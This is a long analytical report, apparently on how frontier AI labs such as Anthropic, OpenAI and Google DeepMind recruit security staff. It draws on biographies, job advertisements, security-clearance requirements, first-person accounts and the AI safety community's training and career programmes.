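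The firm's 2026 report breaks down the staff of six labs by function, with 9.2% in human resources and recruiting, 5.1% in finance and 2.3% in law, but gives no figure for security. Fortune (2026) reported data from Zeki, another workforce-data company, on which labs were winning researchers and advanced engineers in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, also without separating out security staff.

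Thinknum's *OpenAI salary data reveals new strategic focus on AI Safety and Security* treats security as a separate team. It found that OpenAI was offering a premium for security roles across 451 open vacancies. Advertised pay indicates how much a company wants to hire people, but it doesn't show where the company recruits them.

### Who is missing, and why community membership hardly appears

Conferences invite senior people who are allowed to talk about their work. An engineer who manages encryption keys for model weights has little reason to speak in public, and a spy looking for someone to bribe could start with the speaker list. People from intelligence agencies may be especially discreet. The sample therefore probably contains too many managers and researchers, and too few junior engineers and former intelligence officers. Junior staff are also the most likely to have come through a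 course or fellowship.

Membership of the safety community is even harder to identify from these biographies. One member of Anthropic's security team was active in effective altruism, but his conference biography did not mention it. The biography, still available on InfoconDB, an archive of security conferences, covered rollerblading, climbing trees and the long-term future of technology, and gave readers no reason to connect him with the community.

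Other ties are evident only from where a biography was published. MATS says that Anthropic's technical lead for infrastructure security mentors its fellows on a project about reaching the two highest of RAND's five security levels. A shorter MATS biography lists her job and current work but no earlier employer. Her mentoring shows a current connection to the community, but not whether she had one before she joined Anthropic.

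An event's speaker list is no better as a register of members, because sharing a stage with people from safety organisations is at most a hint of membership. AI Security Forum's *Speakers* lists an Anthropic security engineer alongside staff from Coefficient Giving, which funds AI safety work, and Redwood Research, which studies the risks of misaligned AI. It also lists a programme manager from DARPA, the US military research agency, and the security chief of Oracle's cloud business.

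None of the 24 biographies mentions membership of the safety community before the person joined a lab, but quite a few of the 24 could still have belonged to it. If six were members and each had a one-in-ten chance of mentioning it in a professional biography, the chance that none of the six would do so is 0.9^6, or about 53%. The one-in-ten figure is invented, but the true figure is probably low, given the purpose of such biographies. The sample therefore gives a minimum of zero for the community's share and no useful maximum.

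## What the labs' job advertisements ask for

A lab may not hire the kind of person it advertises for, but job advertisements cover junior posts and discreet teams whose members never speak at conferences. In a set of 23 security advertisements, seven required an active security clearance, which in practice means a career in government or at a company with classified contracts. One called for experience at a large technology firm. Most of the others were open to anyone with enough relevant experience. Of the 17 advertisements in the set that specified a number of years, 16 required at least five.

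The set has 12 advertisements from Anthropic, nine from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, found on the labs' careers pages and on job boards that copy them. Like the biographies, it is a convenience sample. Each job passes the duties test, and each advertisement gives at least some requirements. Where a lab published several versions of an advertisement, only the latest is included. The set excludes research posts, such as Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, Cyber Gemini, DeepMind* (2026), which called for five years' work with large language models. Twelve of the advertisements date from 2025 or 2026. The other 11 are undated but probably come from the same period.

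### Jobs that need a clearance

A US security clearance is official permission to see classified material. People can apply for one only if a government agency or a company with classified work sponsors them. A lab that requires an active clearance is therefore looking for someone who does classified work or recently stopped.

The strictest requirements are in OpenAI's advertisement for a *Senior Special Programs Security Manager (CSSO/CPSO)*. Applicants must already have Top Secret eligibility, access to Sensitive Compartmented Information (intelligence material under extra controls) and a current counterintelligence polygraph (a lie-detector test about spying and sabotage). OpenAI also wants someone who has been a contractor's security officer, who answers to a government customer for protecting its secrets inside a company.

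OpenAI asked for active clearances in four other jobs. *Industrial Security CSSO/CPSO*, for a similar officer, required at least five years' experience, and the Washington version added a full-scope polygraph, which also covers personal conduct. *Head of Industrial Security*, advertised in 2025, required at least ten years' experience. The other two jobs were *Personnel Security Specialist* and *Program Manager, Industrial Security*. Anthropic also asked for active clearances in two jobs. Its *Facility Security Officer (FSO)* job required ten years' experience, and it wanted a specialist with extensive experience of classified contracts to manage employees' clearances.

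People in these jobs run the secure rooms, vetting and inspections that the government requires before a company can do classified work. Anthropic's officer also supports the company's work with agencies to test models for national security risks. A lab's need for these staff depends on how much government work it does, and would presumably exist even if nobody were trying to steal model weights.

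A clearance doesn't show who a recruit's last employer was. OpenAI wanted its programme manager to have both an active clearance and industrial-security experience with "a large Fortune 500 Tech Firm". Amazon, Microsoft and Google all do classified work, so a candidate could meet both conditions without ever having been a government employee. Under the last-employer rule, that person would count as a recruit from a large technology firm.

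Two other jobs had looser conditions. For its *Global Detection and Response Lead*, OpenAI would accept someone willing and eligible to obtain a Top Secret clearance. That excludes most people who aren't US citizens, but an engineer who has never worked for the government could still qualify. Anthropic treated a clearance as an advantage for a specialist in public-sector compliance.

Staff with security clearances don't appear to get the highest pay. OpenAI advertised $158,000 to $225,000 plus shares for a special programmes manager, and $293,000 to $385,000 plus shares for a detection and response engineer, who needs no clearance. The duties are too different for a close comparison, but the gap suggests that OpenAI has to pay more for engineering skill than for a clearance.

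### Experience and previous employers

Among the 17 advertisements that gave a minimum number of years of experience, the median was eight. The longest requirements were for managers. Anthropic's *Head of Security Risk* and *Head of Resilience Operations, Global Safety, Intelligence & Security*, which covers physical security and workplace safety, both required at least 15 years.

Engineers needed less experience. Anthropic asked for eight years in its advertisements for *Staff+ Software Security Engineer* (2026) and *Staff+ Security Engineer, Risk Engineering*, and seven in the one for *Security Software Engineer, Detection Platform Infrastructure*. Google DeepMind asked for eight years of coding in *Senior Software Engineer, Product Security, DeepMind* (2026) and five years of attacking computer systems or machine-learning models in *Senior Security Engineer, Agentic Red Team, DeepMind*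 (2026).

Some requirements indirectly favour candidates from large technology firms. Anthropic's *Senior Software Security Engineer* called for experience with "critical systems at scale". For *Security Engineer, Corporate Security* (2026), a job protecting laptops and accounts, the company preferred someone who had enforced a security change across many users. Several advertisements also mention Kubernetes, software for running programs across many machines. Kubernetes began at Google, but so many companies now use it that Google staff have little advantage.

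Other requirements favour experience at smaller companies. Anthropic wanted its senior software security engineer to have supported fast-paced start-up teams, and it preferred candidates with start-up experience for the role of *Security Engineer, Detection & Response*. It wanted its head of risk to have built or expanded a risk programme at a "high-growth technology company", which could be a firm of a few hundred people. These preferences fit the biographies, which show that several engineers had built security teams at growing companies.

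The advertisements for investigators treat government experience as useful but not essential. OpenAI's *Secure Manufacturing & Stealth Investigator* called for eight years of investigations and accepted counterintelligence as one of several backgrounds. Anthropic's *Insider Risk Investigator* called for five to eight years and listed government or defence work as an advantage. By August 2026, Anthropic had added a condition, absent from its April version, of at least one to two years in the private sector. Taken literally, this excludes candidates straight from the FBI, but not the FBI veterans who had worked at Twitter before joining OpenAI.

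In the table, a dash marks anything not established. "Mission" means the lab mentioned its mission or a sense of mission but did not clearly ask for an interest in AI safety.

| Lab | Job | Date | Minimum years | Background | Clearance | Interest in AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Special programmes manager | 2026 | No figure | Contractor security officer | Active, polygraph | Absent |
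| OpenAI | Industrial security officer | – | 5 | Facility or contractor security officer | Active | – |
| OpenAI | Personnel security specialist | – | – | Access to classified programmes | Active | – |
| OpenAI | Industrial security programme manager | – | 5 | Industrial security at a large technology firm | Active | – |
| OpenAI | Head of industrial security | 2025 | 10 | Industrial security | Active | – |
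| OpenAI | Detection and response lead | – | 10 | Cybersecurity | Active or eligible | Mission |
| OpenAI | Insider threat engineer | By Dec 2025 | 5 | Detection, response or insider risk | None | Absent |
| OpenAI | Manufacturing investigator | – | 8 | Investigations | None | Absent |
| OpenAI | Detection and response engineer | – | No figure | Detection or response | None | Absent |
| Anthropic | Facility security officer | 2025 | 10 | Industrial security | Active | – |
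| Anthropic | Personnel security specialist | 2026 | No figure | Classified contracts | Active | – |
| Anthropic | Public-sector compliance specialist | – | – | Government compliance | Preferred | – |
| Anthropic | Detection and response engineer | Feb 2026 | 3 or 5 | Software, or detection and response | None | Absent |
| Anthropic | Detection platform engineer | – | 7 | Software | None | Absent |
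| Anthropic | Senior software security engineer | – | 5 | Software | None | Required |
| Anthropic | Staff software security engineer | Feb 2026 | 8 | Software and security | None | Required |
| Anthropic | Staff risk engineer | June 2026 | 8 | Software or security | None | Required |
| Anthropic | Corporate security engineer | Aug 2026 | No figure | Securing devices and accounts | None | Mission |
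| Anthropic | Insider risk investigator | Aug 2026 | 5 | Investigations, some in the private sector | None | Required |
| Anthropic | Head of security risk | – | 15 | Risk management | None | Absent |
| Anthropic | Head of resilience operations | – | 15 | Physical security and workplace safety | None | Mission |
| Google DeepMind | Agentic red team engineer | July 2026 | 5 | Attacking systems or models | – | – |
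| Google DeepMind | Product security engineer | Aug 2026 | 8 | Coding | – | – |

### What a newcomer could apply for

Anthropic's detection and response job had the lowest threshold in the table. Applicants needed three years of software engineering, with security experience a plus, "and/or" five years in detection or a similar field. Anthropic had set the same requirement in March 2025 and was advertising the job again in February 2026. A software engineer who had learned security through the talent pipeline could meet this requirement, although Anthropic also wanted experience of handling incidents as part of a team.

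Two of the engineering jobs had no stated minimum number of years of experience, but OpenAI wanted hands-on experience of detecting threats or responding to incidents, and Anthropic described its corporate security post as senior. In an advertisement outside the set, *Research Engineer, Security and Privacy, DeepMind* (2026), Google DeepMind called for five years in software but only two in security and privacy. A course could help an experienced engineer move towards jobs like these, but it couldn't replace the years of engineering.

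OpenAI opened one security job, *Security Engineer, Insider Risk Detection and Response*, to junior as well as mid-level and senior candidates because it was hiring several engineers. In the advertisement posted on 10 June 2025, applicants needed experience in security or a related field, but no minimum number of years. In another version, OpenAI required at least five years and sought only "mid-level and senior candidates".

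OpenAI's stricter advertisement, which doesn't accept juniors, is almost certainly the later one. It was online by December 2025 and still there in September 2026, whereas a job board has marked the advertisement open to juniors, *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection and Response*, as closed. The stricter one also asks for experience of running incidents. OpenAI may have filled its junior places, or decided that it needed people who could lead an investigation from the start.

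Anthropic's closest equivalent is a fellowship in AI security. *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program*, a notice from the University of Southern California's Viterbi School of Engineering, recommends the January 2027 round to recent graduates. Applicants need strong Python programming and an interest in reducing catastrophic risks from AI, but no doctorate or previous machine-learning experience. Constellation, a Berkeley centre for AI safety research, has managed applications and interviews for Anthropic, so the safety community has had a direct part in the selection.

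Anthropic says more than 40% of fellows in previous cohorts received full-time offers. That figure doesn't measure how many joined the security department. Anthropic lists the fellowship among its research roles, so many of the offers were probably for research.

### Interest in AI safety

Four advertisements, all from Anthropic, clearly ask for an interest in AI safety. Anthropic listed "passion for AI safety" as a minimum qualification for its risk engineer and put nearly the same phrase in the main list of qualifications for its staff software security engineer. It wanted its senior software security engineer to be interested in alignment as well, and its insider-risk investigator to understand what is at stake in AI safety. In two other advertisements, Anthropic said its corporate security engineer and head of resilience operations had to care about the company's mission.

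By contrast, Anthropic included no such criterion for its detection engineers or its head of security risk. They protect the same company as the software security engineers, so the difference may depend more on who wrote the advertisement than on what the job requires. The phrase about passion is so similar in two advertisements that someone probably copied it from a template.

OpenAI did not ask for an interest in AI safety in four of its advertisements. The closest criterion for its insider threat engineer was being "motivated by securing transformative technology", which someone with no view on catastrophic risk could meet. It wanted its detection lead to be "mission-oriented".

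Someone who has spent years in the safety community can give better evidence of interest than a newcomer, but none of the advertisements appears to require membership, a course or published work. Anthropic told would-be insider-risk investigators that they didn't need experience in the AI field. A security engineer from a bank could meet the criterion by explaining thoughtfully why the work matters.

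Anthropic may also judge motivation even when an advertisement doesn't mention it. On the application form for its head of security risk, Anthropic asks why the candidate wants to work there, says it values the answer highly, and suggests 200 to 400 words. It asks the same question on the forms for its risk engineer and insider-risk investigator. A candidate could answer well without mentioning AI safety, but a member of the safety community would probably find the question easier than most candidates would.

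### The interview process

The candidate guide that carries Anthropic's name describes five stages for security engineers. Candidates take a coding test, design a secure and reliable system, and present a technical project of their choice. They then have online interviews over two days, covering technical questions, more system design and teamwork. Finally, Anthropic speaks to their referees. Candidates for manager roles start with a discussion of their past leadership and have no separate coding test, but they also present a project and design a security system.

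The guide is hosted on a third-party website, and its author is unconfirmed. Parts of its team descriptions match Anthropic's staff software security advertisement almost word for word, so the writer either worked for Anthropic or borrowed from its advertisements. The stages are plausible but may be out of date, and the guide says they can change.

If the guide is accurate, engineers must show they can code before anyone examines their career in detail. That would help a capable programmer from a course or fellowship, but someone who had never held a security job would find it harder to present a substantial project. No stage is specifically about AI safety, although an interviewer could raise it at any point.

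### From vacancies to hires

Labs can waive many of their stated requirements. Anthropic tells people to apply even if they don't meet every qualification, and says that not all strong candidates will meet them all. Someone with six years of strong experience might get a job advertised as requiring eight. A security clearance is harder to waive, because the government decides who can see classified information. The clearance requirements are therefore probably a better guide to who gets hired than the years of experience.

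Job advertisements would not show whether a lab hired someone through a referral. A manager may hire a trusted former colleague without advertising the job, or may write the advertisement with that person in mind.

Vacancies that are hard to fill also stay online longer, so they are overrepresented in a collection of advertisements. Suppose a lab fills ten security jobs a year that require a clearance, advertising each for six months, and 40 that don't, advertising each for six weeks. On an average day, it would have about five advertisements for jobs that require a clearance and between four and five for the rest. Jobs requiring a clearance would make up more than half of its advertisements but only a fifth of its hires.

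## First-person accounts from people who belonged to both worlds

Three people who worked on security at Anthropic have described parts of their careers in interviews, on a personal website and in online discussions with other effective altruists. Jeffrey Ladish ran a security consultancy, Nova DasSarma came from start-ups, and Jason Clinton, the lab's first CISO, came from Google. Accounts like these can show why someone applied or who recommended them, which job advertisements can't.

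Ladish, Clinton and DasSarma each also had some tie to effective altruism or the AI safety community, so whether they came from industry or from the community depends on the classification rule. None of them counts as coming from the safety community under the two rules based on employers, but Ladish and Clinton do under the membership rule, and perhaps DasSarma.

### Anthropic's security work before April 2023

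Anthropic had people working on security at least a year before it appointed a CISO. In an interview recorded in March 2022 and released that June, Rob Wiblin introduced DasSarma, then the lab's lead systems architect, as responsible for both its information security and its computing systems. The interview was for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation linked to effective altruism.

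DasSarma got her job at Anthropic through a friend at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. The friend was discussing research with someone at the lab, who mentioned that it needed help with infrastructure, and the friend suggested DasSarma.

DasSarma had studied information systems at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, run computers for university research teams, and worked as a data engineer at technology companies, including several start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator. In her spare time, she had built a bot that warned moderators when an online conversation was turning nasty. She thought Anthropic valued the experience this gave her of running machine-learning models for real users.

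In high school she read LessWrong, an online forum known for its discussions of AI risk. She then drifted away and came across the subject again after returning to the San Francisco Bay Area. She told Wiblin that she worked at Anthropic partly because a shortage of infrastructure was holding back safety research. The community's ideas seem to have influenced her choice of employer, but a friend made the introduction.

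It is debatable whether she counts as security staff. When Wiblin asked what she was working on, she first described getting enough computing power for experiments, and she later called her role "more on the infrastructure end". If infrastructure was her main duty, she fails the duties test, even though she was responsible for the lab's security.

Today's much larger team would recognise the security problems she described. She worried about insiders, criminals and foreign states. She said a lab could limit who had direct access to the weights, check the backgrounds of new staff, and set alarms for odd behaviour, such as someone opening files from Nebraska when every employee was in San Francisco. She also worried that AI developers were running code written by their models without isolating it properly.

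Anthropic was recruiting security engineers at the time. DasSarma said experience with a large system was important, but that people from very broad backgrounds could contribute because so many basic improvements were still needed. She considered a creative mindset most important. Anthropic has set a stricter standard in its more recent advertisements, asking for at least five years' experience in most of them. The lab may have become more selective as it grew, though podcast guests who want people to apply also tend to sound more welcoming than advertisements do.

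Ladish worked on Anthropic's security through Gordian, a consultancy he had founded. On his website, he says he helped build the lab's information security programme, whereas his conference biography on InfoconDB places him "on the security team at Anthropic". Both could be accurate, because consultants often work as part of a client's team, but it is unclear whether Anthropic ever employed him directly. His team biography mentioned rollerblading and climbing trees but not effective altruism.

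Ladish came to security by an unusual route. He has a degree in evolutionary biology and had been CISO at a company called Reserve, according to a Stanford University biography. He also worked with a Stanford research group on technologies that people can use for both good and harm, and helped organise a biosecurity summit in February 2020. Gordian mainly worked on operational security but also gave some biosecurity advice. Ladish says he has helped dozens of technology companies, philanthropic organisations and projects focused on existential risk set up secure systems. He later founded Palisade Research, which studies how AI systems could hack or deceive people.

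Despite his own background, Ladish thinks much of the expertise labs need is at Google. In *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish*, Filan asked him how labs could become more secure. Ladish guessed that Google's top security people could supply about 70% of the knowledge needed, and that the rest would require new research. He said security staff at an ordinary company might supply 20%, and called both figures rough. He also said people could contribute useful ideas without 20 years' experience.

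### Clinton's ties to effective altruism

While he was still at Google, Clinton told other effective altruists online that he was "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate part of the salary. He had been donating every year. He had met one person in the discussion at a picnic in San Francisco the year before. He had also given an hour's training to a Facebook group for effective altruists interested in information security, on how to form and train a security team spread across different places. Until then, he had long read the movement's forum without posting.

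These ties to effective altruism don't establish that he was working on AI safety. The charity he chose as a benchmark fights malaria, and his later book club was for people working on any of the movement's causes. Nothing he wrote in those discussions suggests that he had worked on catastrophic risks from AI before joining Anthropic.

None of this appears in his professional biographies. The one published by the National Cryptologic Foundation mentions a programming book he wrote, but not his donations or the group he taught.

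### Why he thought senior engineers stay at large firms

Clinton was responding to an 80,000 Hours career guide, which reported that charities struggled to hire extremely talented software engineers. He thought the main problem was what those employers had to offer.

Large technology firms pay top salaries and readily take people back if a job elsewhere doesn't work out. A small organisation may collapse, and in Clinton's experience many of those linked to effective altruism were badly managed. He would have wanted at least five hours with a founder before accepting a job, but a founder with hundreds of applicants could not give everyone that much time. He also worried about retirement. With the median Bay Area house costing $1.3 million, he thought someone who wanted to settle there might need about $2 million in savings, or $3 million to $4 million with a family and a partner who didn't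 work.

Donating made it even harder for engineers to leave their jobs. An engineer who gives away enough money can feel that he is already living a moral life, so a new employer has to offer something better than that feeling. Clinton called this a "trap" and said he felt tempted by it himself every year.

He also gave figures that he described as intuitions. A top performer who stayed at a large firm had a 40–60% chance of being able to donate over $1 million a year during the last ten years of a career, and a more than 95% chance of being able to donate over $100,000 a year. Those odds imply that the person could donate an expected total of at least $4.5 million to $6.4 million over the decade. An early-stage organisation had about a 20% chance of surviving five years and being effective. Leaving a large firm for an early-stage organisation and returning to a large firm after two years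 would cost about $2 million in lifetime earnings.

The comparison is incomplete because Clinton didn't put a value on the good a successful organisation would do. He acknowledged that it could be worth far more than the donations, and that he didn't know the odds.

One participant replied that most of these obstacles also apply to ordinary start-ups and political campaigns, and that many founders would find five hours for a strong candidate after making an offer. The same person later agreed that it wasn't obvious Clinton should stop earning to give. Another argued that the movement should treat him as a customer of its talent pipeline and try to provide more of what he wanted. When someone asked whether guaranteed income after a failed job would help, Clinton said it would make offers more attractive to people early or midway through their careers.

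Clinton did eventually leave Google, but for Anthropic, which had fewer of these weaknesses. Nine months after he arrived, it had roughly 300 employees and had raised over $7 billion, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. Some of that money may have come in after he accepted the job, and the terms of his offer are unknown. His move is still consistent with his argument, since a well-funded lab can offer pay and job security that a small charity can't.

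### The book club and the 18-month method

Clinton announced a security book club in *EA Infosec* (2023), a post for anyone who considered themselves aligned with effective altruism. He wanted to address a shortage of people with security skills across the movement's causes. The club would meet by video for an hour every two weeks from 1 April 2023, for about 11 meetings. Each meeting would cover two chapters of a dense technical book on building secure and reliable systems. Clinton would pick themes from the chapters and ask members for their views, spending five to ten minutes on each theme. People in the United States, Britain and Australia had already signed up.

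Clinton recommended that club members have about three years of practical engineering experience, though he thought someone with a master's degree in computer science and no hands-on experience might also cope. When a reader asked which parts would be too hard for recent graduates, he answered, "Unfortunately, all of it." He expected members to relate the book's ideas to real systems and organisations, which required experience with them.

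He had used the same book at Google. His team there included security specialists and general software engineers with an interest in security, and he retrained the engineers in an 18-month programme. They spent the first five months reading and discussing the book. They also practised, and they shadowed colleagues who were reviewing the security of real systems.

One reader of the announcement couldn't see how so few meetings amounted to five months of training. Clinton estimated one to two hours of reading before each meeting, so a member who attended all 11 would spend 22 to 33 hours in total on reading and meetings. Clinton replied that these hours covered only the theory, and that members would need to practise by themselves to get the full benefit. He also called the club a significant first step, but not enough for a career change.

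Clinton said the programme had succeeded at Google, but he didn't say how many engineers completed it or how he judged them. Google also paid those engineers, and they could work on large systems alongside experienced colleagues, advantages that a volunteer reading in the evenings would lack. The book club could reproduce the programme's reading, but shadowing and supervised practice require an employer.

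The club's results are unknown. Readers later asked how the first round had gone, but nobody had answered on the page by August 2026. Clinton joined Anthropic in the same month that the club was due to start. If he ran it as planned, its members were in regular contact with the security chief of a growing lab for most of the spring and summer. He could have hired some of them, but there is no evidence that he did.

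Clinton still favoured retraining when he spoke to VentureBeat nine months into his new job. He said AI security experts didn't exist, so he was looking for the best security engineers who were willing to learn quickly. Some of the people he had retrained at Google started as general software engineers, but at Anthropic he seems to have wanted people who already knew security and could learn about AI.

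Clinton said in *Securing the AI-Powered Future* (2025) that Anthropic's desire to hire junior and entry-level staff was "sort of waning" because AI could do much of their work. He was talking about the whole company, including IT, compliance, security engineering and physical security. As an executive of a company that sells AI, he has a commercial reason to say this, but it is consistent with the years of experience that Anthropic's job advertisements specify. Lower demand for junior staff is bad news for courses aimed at graduates, though less so for courses that help experienced engineers change fields.

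### The three cases under each rule

| Person | Last-employer rule | Main-career rule | Membership rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey Ladish | Other companies, if his own consultancy counts | Probably other companies | Safety community |
| Nova DasSarma | Probably other companies and start-ups | Unclear: start-ups or universities | Uncertain |
| Jason Clinton | Large technology firms | Large technology firms | Safety community, if effective altruist groups count |

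Clinton's case is the only one that supports the claim that most recruits came from large technology firms and government, and it does so under both employer-based rules. He is also the clearest example of someone whose ties to effective altruism those rules ignore.

The last-employer rule fits Ladish badly because he owned his previous employer, Gordian, and may never have left it. Anthropic was one of Gordian's clients. Classifying Gordian as an ordinary company also hides that some of its other clients were existential-risk projects, so he gained part of his professional experience by serving the community. His classification under the membership rule is based on that work, his biosecurity activities and his involvement in effective altruism.

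Whether DasSarma belonged to both worlds depends on how much involvement counts as membership. Reading a forum as a teenager is not enough. She also co-founded Hofvarpnir Studios, a non-profit that aimed to give academics computing power for AI safety research. She qualifies if she did so before joining Anthropic, but probably not if she did so afterwards, even though she had known about the community's concerns for years.

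A stricter definition that counted only people already working on AI risk would also exclude Clinton, even though he had taught an effective altruist group. The number of these three recruits who came from the community could therefore range from one to three, depending on the definition.

### Whether the community brought Clinton to Anthropic

Clinton gave money to effective altruist charities, trained members of the movement and then joined Anthropic, whose staff had ties to it. None of the available sources describes how Anthropic found him, so they don't show whether the movement recruited him. VentureBeat reported only that he had come from Google after 11 years there, and his biographies add nothing about the appointment.

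Clinton could have come to Anthropic in several ways. Someone in the movement could have recommended him, perhaps even Ladish, who shared his interest in security and had worked for Anthropic. A recruiter could have approached him because he led a team that defended Chrome's infrastructure against state attackers, which is close to what a lab needs. He could also have heard about the job and applied. Foresight Institute's *2024 AGI* (2024) lists a workshop where Clinton and Ladish both presented, but Clinton had been at Anthropic for about a year by then, so this is no evidence of an earlier connection.

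The origin of his skills is clearer. When he announced the book club, he had no degree but had worked for 24 years, including 11 in security, and had led the Chrome team for three. He brought his knowledge of security to the movement and taught it there using a method he had developed at Google.

His ties to effective altruism may have made him more willing to leave. He told other effective altruists that their organisations could offer work that was more certain to be meaningful than anything at large technology firms. That belief would probably make Anthropic more attractive to him than to an equally skilled engineer who had never thought about it. But this is an inference from his general views, and he may have had other reasons for moving.

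### Accounts from OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The closest comparison at OpenAI is the writer of the newsletter tl;dr sec, who joined in 2026 to lead the company's "Cyber efforts". He wrote that he had been happy at the security company Semgrep and wasn't looking for a new job when an OpenAI recruiter contacted him. In his short announcement, he described the offer as a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity and mentioned no connection to the safety community. He had begun a longer account of his decision but was too busy to finish it.

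John Flynn has explained why he accepted his job at Google DeepMind, but not how the lab found him. In May 2024, the security heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind appeared together on a podcast, *Securing the Black Box* (de la Garza, Knight and colleagues, 2024), to discuss how language models change attack and defence. The published summary does not mention their recruitment.

There may well be people at both labs who have histories like Clinton's but haven't written about them, since security engineers have no obligation to write about donating to charity or reading a forum.

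The detailed accounts come almost entirely from Anthropic, and from people who started there by April 2023, while it was still small. Their ties to the community also made them easier to find. DasSarma gave her interview to a careers organisation that wanted to recruit listeners into AI safety, and Clinton described his donations because he was talking to other donors. An engineer from Google with no such ties would have had less reason to explain his career in public. If only a third of a lab's early security staff had ties to the community, but they were six times as likely as their colleagues to leave a public account, they would provide three-quarters of the accounts.

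First-person accounts can provide facts that are missing from a CV, such as that a friend recommended DasSarma, or how Clinton compared a well-paid job with the good he might do elsewhere. To learn how common such histories are, a researcher would have to ask everyone in a lab's security department the same questions, including people who have never written about themselves.

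## What the safety community's training and career programmes report

The safety community set out to produce security experts who cared about catastrophic risk, because one of its main funders had tried to hire one and failed. More than seven years later, its training and career programmes have published a good deal about their courses and a little about their graduates' careers, but none appears to have published how many participants took security jobs at a frontier lab.

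### The 2019 appeal

Zabel and Muehlhauser made the original case for working in information security to reduce global catastrophic risk (GCR) in their June 2019 paper, *Information security careers for GCR reduction*. Both worked at Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety work now called Coefficient Giving. They expected states and other skilled attackers to try to steal technology from the leading AI projects. They thought theft could let malicious or careless people be the first to use very powerful AI, and could also speed up a race between developers, leaving less time for safety research.

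Open Philanthropy had been looking since February 2018 for a full-time security specialist to help the organisations it funded. Senior security people repeatedly described a seller's market. Strong candidates could choose between jobs that paid six or seven figures and put them in charge of large teams, whereas a foundation offered less prestige and an unfamiliar role. Open Philanthropy was also cautious because whoever it hired would learn where its grantees' systems were weak, and grantees might not feel free to turn away a specialist their funder had sent.

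Zabel and Muehlhauser therefore suggested that people already worried about catastrophic risk consider learning security. They thought such people would find these jobs more attractive than other experts did, and would pay more attention to state attackers. The most promising candidates had a technical background and would be content with an ordinary security career if no suitable job appeared. Their best guess was that candidates should train in a top industry team, such as Google's, or at an agency such as the NSA or its British counterpart, GCHQ.

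Under the last-employer rule, someone who followed this advice and then joined a lab would count as evidence that most recruits came from large technology firms and government, even though the pipeline had led them to those employers. One reader replied that the post had led them to apply for a six-month internal rotation as a security engineer at Google, which they were about to start.

The two authors estimated that organisations working on catastrophic risk, in biosecurity as well as AI, could use about 3 to 15 such experts at the time. They thought demand would more likely than not exceed 25 within ten years, and found it at least plausible that it would exceed 75. Anthropic alone listed roughly two dozen security openings in April 2026. Because the original plan was for a small number of specialists, labs would have had to recruit most of their security staff elsewhere even if it had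 fully succeeded.

### Whether labs could simply hire professionals

One commenter on the 2019 post had hired security consultants a couple of times and found it no harder than other hiring. The commenter thought an organisation that wanted help encrypting its cloud servers could probably find someone, perhaps for more than $200 an hour, and suspected that the shortage applied only to much harder work, such as inventing cryptographic methods.

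The reply was that Open Philanthropy mostly needed a security officer instead, someone who could work out which attackers an unusual organisation faced, build partly custom defences, weigh them against the inconvenience to staff, and train people to use them. The few consultants it had tried had not met its needs.

That answer is more convincing for a charity than for a frontier lab. A lab can pay market rates and offer a job title that other employers recognise, and an ambitious engineer may find its problems as interesting as Google's. Most of the reasons Open Philanthropy's search failed therefore hardly apply to labs. The remaining argument is that someone who cares about catastrophic risk will do the same job better.

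Ladish and Lennart Heim, an AI governance researcher, wrote a sequel in 2022, when Ladish was working on Anthropic's security. They argued that ordinary good practice would not be enough because attackers have so many ways into a modern AI system. The Linux kernel, one component among many, has over 20 million lines of code, and the GPT-3 paper had 31 authors, each of whom presumably had a laptop that someone could attack. Ladish and Heim's examples of past failures included Pegasus, spyware that could take over an iPhone without its owner touching anything, and the 2020 hijacking of famous Twitter accounts, probably by teenagers. They planned to give career advice in a later post.

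Some readers doubted that any company could keep out the most capable states. Ladish thought the question was open and worth testing. If the doubters are right, extra security staff would still help against criminals and weaker states, but stopping the strongest states would depend on other measures, such as treaties.

In a career review for 80,000 Hours, Jarrah Bloomfield recommended that newcomers spend their first few years wherever they could learn fastest from experienced colleagues. These places included technology companies, financial firms, specialist security firms and government cyber agencies, while small charities often had too few staff to train anyone. Bloomfield preferred defensive jobs to penetration testing (breaking into clients' systems to find flaws) because defensive work gave a broader view of how an organisation protects itself. A degree helped but was not essential,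 and some people could start on an IT help desk.

Ladish contributed to the review, and Bloomfield thanked another person for comments whom the AI Security Forum lists among its advisers as a security engineer at Anthropic. Both of the people credited with helping have therefore worked on security at Anthropic. This is good evidence of contact between the training and career programmes and the lab, but it doesn't show that career advice led either person to work there.

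One reader of the review returned to the argument about consultants, asking why an organisation couldn't hire ordinary professionals and explain what it was worried about. Someone replied with the case of a company with altruistic goals. The company had told its contractors that winning sales was not why it wanted security, but they still wrote a security policy telling staff not to lose the company a sale. In a second case, a CISO at a large technology company recommended that AI labs buy cyber insurance, which would compensate the lab after a theft but do nothing for other people harmed by the stolen model.

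The insurance story is better evidence for the pipeline, because the CISO was clearly qualified and still thought first about the company's losses. But it is only one conversation, and a lab has months to brief an employee. The sceptical reader suggested that a consultancy could do the briefing, in which case the community would need to train relatively few people. Another reader preferred that each organisation have one person on staff responsible for its security.

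### How the advice changed

*15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (80,000 Hours, 2025) reports that information security made up 91 of the 825 openings (11%) on the 80,000 Hours job board by March 2025. In an interview included there, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, said demand for security people was far ahead of supply. The job board figures count vacancies and don't show whether anyone who used the board got a job.

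The 2019 post was mainly for people who cared about catastrophic risk and could learn security. *AI security*, a 2026 career review from 80,000 Hours, instead favours people who already have security experience, arguing that they can learn what they need about AI far more easily than an AI specialist can learn security. It advises them to start applying for jobs immediately. It gives beginners a shorter list of suggestions, such as becoming expert in one narrow subfield or joining a research fellowship.

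80,000 Hours also offers one-to-one career advice, but the review gives no figure for how many advisees went on to work in security at a lab.

### Bootcamps, fellowships and grants

The best-documented course made the same change within a year. The first AI Security Bootcamp ran for four weeks in London in August 2025, with Open Philanthropy's support. It taught AI safety researchers and engineers who knew some machine learning but were fairly new to security. They studied cryptography, networks, the security of AI hardware and attacks on models, mostly by programming in pairs. In the last week, each participant did a project with a mentor, such as reproducing a major cyberattack in a controlled setting.

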